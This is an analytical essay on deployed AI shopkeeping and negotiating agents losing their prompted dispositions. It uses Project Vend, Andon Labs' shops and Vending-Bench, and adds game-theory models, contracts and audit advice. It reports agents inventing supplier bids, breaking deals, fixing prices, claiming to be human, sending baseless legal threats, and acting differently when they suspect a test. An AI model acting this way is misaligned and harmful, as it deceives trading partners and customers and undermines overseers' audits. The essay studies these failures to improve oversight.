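The cause was in the software that connected the agent to its chat channels. It added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording the requests that reached the model. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters in the first request to 27,478 in the second. The second request still included the 21 earlier messages, but not the persona or the heartbeat instructions.

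The main experiment varied the persona prompt and the number of heartbeats before the user's greeting. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise that the user was writing to it, or answered with the code meant for heartbeats.

| Heartbeats before the greeting | Failures without the persona prompt | Failures with the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
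| 3 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

Without the prompt, 37 of 40 sessions failed. When Fraile Navarro restored it in time for the greeting, all ten sessions tested were normal.

If repetition had gradually displaced the persona, failures should have become more common with more heartbeats, and some should have occurred with the prompt present. Restoring the prompt should also have helped less, since the heartbeats were still in the history. But the evidence covers at most 15 heartbeats in quick succession, so it cannot rule out slow displacement over months. Zero failures in 46 tests is also compatible with a true failure rate of around 6%.

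When the prompt was missing, the agent's behavior still depended on its history. The agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions resumed after a conversation between the user and Paul that was rich in Paul's character. It did so in eight of ten sessions resumed after a single automatic heartbeat. This fits the idea that a model uses its history as evidence of who it is, although the heartbeat also differed from the conversation in content.

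### Normal replies can hide the change

The user's correction in the original incident seemed to bring Paul back. When Fraile Navarro repeated it in the 37 failed sessions, only 13 returned to ordinary conversation. Follow-up tests then asked agents that had recovered in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had the persona prompt. (These figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the raters disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.)

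In another test, the greeting left out the name "Paul", and none of the ten agents without the prompt showed any obvious confusion. All ten still identified themselves as Claude when asked, so the name had revealed the change rather than caused it.

Paul and a default assistant respond to a greeting in much the same way, so the response cannot show which of them is answering. The same problem would arise when checking whether a social preference has lasted. A purchasing agent that had lost an instruction to be generous could still order the right goods and thank the supplier politely, and only the prices it offered would differ.

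The software also hid some failures. It removed the heartbeat code from replies before delivering them, and it dropped replies that contained nothing else. By Fraile Navarro's count, 9 of the 37 failed replies would never have reached the user, and another 19 would have arrived without the code that showed they had failed.

This evidence comes from one model and one software system, with no money at stake. The problem also differs from a prompt losing its effect while still in the input. But the operator cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which problem has occurred, and would get the agent's default behaviour in both cases.

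### A shop that gave too many discounts

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. The published part of its system prompt includes an instruction to "generate profits" but none about generosity or fairness.

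Claudius gave out many discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. These could be signs of a generous default overriding the goal of profit. But Claudius also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. A generous agent would have made that sale too, so poor judgement must explain at least some of the losses.

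The episode closest to reversion began when an employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of the customers. Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, then offered them again within days. The decision to drop the codes came from a conversation, not the system prompt, so going back on it does not show that the prompt had lost influence. Claudius may have lost track of the decision, since its full history was too long for its context window and it relied on notes. Customers may also have persuaded it to bring the codes back.

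Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, the concessions came from its default behavior. One could test this by running a copy of the shop without the profit instruction and comparing the discounts week by week. The report gives no such comparison and does not show that discounts became larger or more frequent over the month.

Claudius stopped acting in its assigned role once, on 31 March and 1 April. The system prompt described it as a digital agent, but it claimed to have signed a contract in person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. This was drift away from the model's default, since an unprompted Claude model does not normally claim to be human. Claudius returned to normal after inventing an explanation involving April Fool's Day. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, and nothing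 in the account connects it to the discounts.

### From discounts to refunds

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the shop's later months, when it had newer Claude models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. After the chief executive was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale.

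Some of the agents' generosity had moved to another budget line, so an observer who tracked only discounts would have overestimated how much better they were following their profit goal. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius, so it probably had a similar default.

A required procedure helped more. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. Firmer prompts also reduced unwise discounts, though employees grew tired of asking for deals during the same period, which may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice."

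### Persuasion and rival goals

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in company offices, with more than 500 users. It lists discounts given against explicit instructions as a common mistake. This is the most direct evidence from these deployments of agents breaking an instruction about concessions. But the report does not say how often or when this happened, so readers cannot tell whether the agents obeyed at first.

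One agent sold everything for $1 during a "happy hour" and agreed to include a Tesla Cybertruck. It also accepted $1,000 for $50,000 in store credit. At a customer's request, it had been adding scores for "trust" and "business" to its messages, and it seemed to prioritise these scores over profit. The customer appears to have introduced a rival goal. The agent's judgement had also failed, because even a very generous shopkeeper would know that the shop could not supply a Cybertruck for $1.

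Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal and asking whether a plan was feasible helped counter the stream of customer requests. In the happy hour case, a question about the finances led the agent to ask for guidance and eventually cancel orders. Reminders also slowed the loss of personas in conversation, but the finance question also exposed a mistake, so it could have worked by improving the agent's reasoning.

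The agent running a café in Stockholm comes closer to having a prompted disposition. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Andon Labs told the agent, Mona, to make a profit and to be friendly and easygoing. "Easygoing" concerns manner more than money, but an agent could take it as a reason to agree to requests.

In *Vending-Bench*, a talk on Andon Labs' experiments, Petersson (2026) described how Mona, then running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a customer a 99% discount on request. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which was harder to manipulate. It refused to give anything free to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers, though Petersson thought this might have been a good deal. The contrast suggests that concessions depend heavily on the underlying model, but single incidents can't establish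 how often either model would give in.

### Forgotten orders and rules

Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff. Landymore reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed such orders to the limited context window, because the agent can't take an old order into account once it has dropped out of the window. An agent can lose track of past orders and still follow its instruction to be friendly.

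The distinction is less clear at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

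The rule was in Luna's notes rather than in a standing instruction, and Luna had apparently stopped consulting it, so the leniency may reflect forgetting rather than a strict manager's reversion to a lenient default. The intervention both restored the rule and hinted that the employee might have to be dismissed. A reminder of the rule alone would have shown whether forgetting was the whole problem.

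Profits are little help in separating these explanations. From 4 March to 22 June, the Claude-run store had $17,194 in revenue and $15,744 in token costs, the price of running the model (AI Engineer, 2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases at the café on most days. A shop with so few customers would lose money however hard its agent bargained.

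### Long simulations of a vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the simulation that preceded these shops, allows repeated runs. It gave each model $500, a vending machine and up to 2,000 messages to run the business. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now out of date.

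Every model had runs that collapsed, usually after a small misunderstanding. An agent would assume that a delivery had arrived, fail to stock the machine, and then pursue an imaginary problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money without delivering, and it sent increasingly hostile demands, ending with one second's notice of legal destruction. The products had in fact arrived, so Haiku was retaliating for a fraud that had never happened, but someone who read only the emails might conclude that a fair trading partner had turned aggressive.

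Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation (0.167) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. The correlation is based on only nine model averages, so it is weak evidence either way, but the variation in timing does not suggest that a full memory triggers the collapse.

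Later versions also score agents on money, so their results measure business skill. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which the agent tries to run the business profitably. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents manage 20 machines for 180 days, and four of five models earned less than a simple rule-based program.

Recent models have also pursued profit ruthlessly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that called for refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the same competition and soon undercut it. When an agent told only to make money breaks a deal,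 it hasn't lost a cooperative disposition, but a rival that relied on the deal is harmed just as much as if it had.

### How much risk of reversion can cooperation bear?

Suppose a firm trades repeatedly with an agent whose operator has prompted it to cooperate. The firm wants to cooperate too, but it knows the agent may one day revert to a selfish default. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how large this risk can be before the firm should stop cooperating.

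The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The firm cares only about its own payoff, and each round counts δ times as much as the one before. This discount factor can also stand for the chance that the relationship continues.
- The agent plays grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the firm defects and then defects forever.
- Before each round, an agent that has not yet reverted does so with probability h. From then on, it always defects.
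- The firm knows h, which stays constant. It discovers a reversion only when the agent defects, and then defects too.
- Neither side can leave, renegotiate or replace the agent.

Payoffs here are relative to mutual defection, which gives each agent 1 point per round. On this scale, mutual cooperation is worth 2 points per round to each agent, defecting on a cooperator is worth 4, and cooperating with a defector is worth −1.

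Let V be the value of cooperating until the agent reverts. With probability 1 − h, the agent cooperates, so the firm gets 2 and faces the same situation in the next round. With probability h, the firm loses 1, and both sides defect from then on, which adds nothing. So

V = (1 − h)(2 + δV) − h, which gives V = (2 − 3h) / (1 − δ(1 − h)).

If the firm defects now, it gains 4 provided the agent has not reverted, and nothing afterwards. That is worth 4(1 − h). Since every round before a defection looks the same, there is no need to consider plans to defect later. Cooperation is worthwhile when V is at least 4(1 − h). Writing s for 1 − h, this becomes

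4δs² − s − 1 ≥ 0, or s ≥ (1 + √(1 + 16δ)) / 8δ.

With δ = 0.6, s must be at least 0.887, so h can be at most about 11%. With δ = 0.9, s must be at least 0.684, so h can be at most about 32%. If the agent never reverts, δ must be at least one half, as in the ordinary repeated game.

A patient firm can therefore tolerate an unreliable partner. At h = 32%, the agent cooperates for only about two more rounds on average. But with δ = 0.9, even a 2% risk per round lowers the value of cooperation from 20 points to 16.4.

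The agent's own operator also loses. It gets 5 instead of 3 in the round when the agent reverts, but 1 instead of 3 in each later round. With δ = 0.9, the operator gains 2 points immediately and loses later payoffs worth 18.

No study has estimated h for a deployed agent, and h is unlikely to be constant. For Paul, the risk was concentrated when the software resumed a session. A firm that could identify such moments might cooperate normally the rest of the time.

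### When a hard bargainer becomes generous

In the opposite case, a buyer tells its agent to bargain hard, but the agent is generous by default. Suppose the goods are worth 100 to the buyer and cost the seller 60, so each deal creates a gain of 40. The prompted agent pays 70 but loses a quarter of its deals because it pushes too hard. After it reverts to its default, it pays 90 and loses no deals.

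| Buyer's agent | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains hard | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Has reverted to generosity | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The seller gains 22.5 and the buyer loses 12.5. The total rises by 10 because more deals go through. If the hard bargainer had never lost a deal, its reversion would have moved 20 from the buyer to the seller without changing the total. A generous default is therefore not necessarily bad for the economy, but the buyer is paying for an agent that no longer works in the buyer's interest.

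The other party's incentives also differ between the two cases. A firm that depends on a cooperative agent wants the prompt to last and will complain as soon as it stops working. A seller facing a hard bargainer wants the prompt to fade and would have no reason to report the change. It could try to speed up the change by keeping early orders small, prolonging the negotiation and asking for a lot of practical help. Requests for practical help returned fictional characters to the default faster in long conversations. One employee did question Claudius's discounts, but operators can't count on customers to object to low prices.

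### Contracts

A contract can make cooperation safer without making reversion less likely. Suppose the agent's operator has to warn the firm of a reversion before the next round. The firm then avoids the loss of 1, and cooperation is worthwhile whenever δ(1 − h) is at least one half. Alternatively, the operator could pay the firm 3 points if its agent defects while the firm is still cooperating. The firm would then get its usual 3 in that round, and V would become 2 / (1 − δ(1 − h)), which is at least 4(1 − h) whenever δ is at least one half.

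| Contract | Highest tolerable h, δ = 0.6 | Highest tolerable h, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11% | 32% |
| Warning before the round | 17% | 44% |
| Payment of 3 points | Any | Any |

Compensation for a single round is therefore enough in this model, even though the firm also loses all later cooperation. In practice, someone has to prove that the agent defected first, which is harder with a late delivery or a vague promise than in a game.

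The promise should concern actions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace where agents traded people's belongings, one participant asked for an agent that negotiated like an exasperated cowboy. An agent could keep sounding like a cowboy while accepting every price the other side proposed. "Treat suppliers fairly" is similarly weak unless the contract adds specific terms, such as a payment deadline and a maximum price cut. A limit on concessions should cover discounts, refunds, credits and free goods together, because an agent limited on only one of these may give more of another.

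Software or people can enforce the most important limits. When customers impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, no order went through because the final purchase needed a person's approval. Andon Labs acknowledges that better identity checks would have prevented the incident. But the approval step worked even though the agent had been fooled, and it would work equally well if the prompt's influence on the agent had faded.

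### Audits late in the relationship

A test at the start would have found nothing wrong with Paul, because the first request contained the whole persona. Auditors therefore need to test an agent again after months of work, especially after restarts, automatic messages and memory summaries. They should also test an unprompted copy with the same history.

Andon Labs has developed a method that would suit such audits. It copies a real agent, including its history, and continues running the copy in a simulation. Petersson reports that this makes agents much less likely to suspect a test, at least for the first few turns. This matters because the model Fable, in a fully simulated business, considered withholding a refund because the customer wasn't real.

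The company used these copies to repeat an incident in which a Gemini-run radio station played a song associated with Nazi marches. Over 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. An auditor could similarly test how an agent responds to a request for a discount, using copies from its first week and sixth month, each with and without the disposition prompt. The four results would give the retained gap for an agent with a real history. The auditor should run more than 25 trials, since a fall from 90% to 70% could easily be chance with so few.

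Everyday monitoring tends to miss slow changes. Andon Labs uses other models to watch its agents, but limits each check to a short stretch of messages to save money. These checks can catch a single striking event, such as a $1 Cybertruck, but not an average discount that rises by half a percentage point a week. The company also reviews longer records periodically, and adding a monthly total of all concessions would cost little.

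### Logs and handovers

An agent's prompt file shows what the operator meant to send. In Paul's case, the file was intact and the visible conversation looked complete, so only a record of the actual requests revealed the fault. Even a simple alarm for changes in the system prompt's length would have caught the loss of 17,176 characters. Operators should also keep the model's unedited replies, since the delivery software may remove the evidence.

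Such a log also helps settle disputes. If the instruction is missing from the request, the operator's software is at fault. If the instruction is there and an unprompted copy behaves the same way, the prompt has probably lost its influence. If only the tested agent makes concessions, a customer's messages or a bad record may be responsible.

Every resumed session is a kind of handover. The software that ran Paul now sends the persona on every turn by default, although Fraile Navarro notes that older versions and a legacy mode still have the fault. Rules that an agent writes for itself also need to be included in every request. If Luna's attendance policy had been included, nobody would have had to tell Luna to look for it.

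When one model replaces another, the history can carry over the old model's habits, as it did in the simulated investment fund. The default behaviour may change too. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that earlier Claude models had shown, although Opus 4.8 still took part in some price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then describes a return to deceptive negotiation, with price-fixing in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations. An upgrade could therefore replace a mild default with a ruthless one while the cooperative prompt stays the same. An operator that had measured the old model's default would have to measure the new one's, and a contract that guarantees only the wording of the prompt would not oblige the operator to tell its trading partners about the change.
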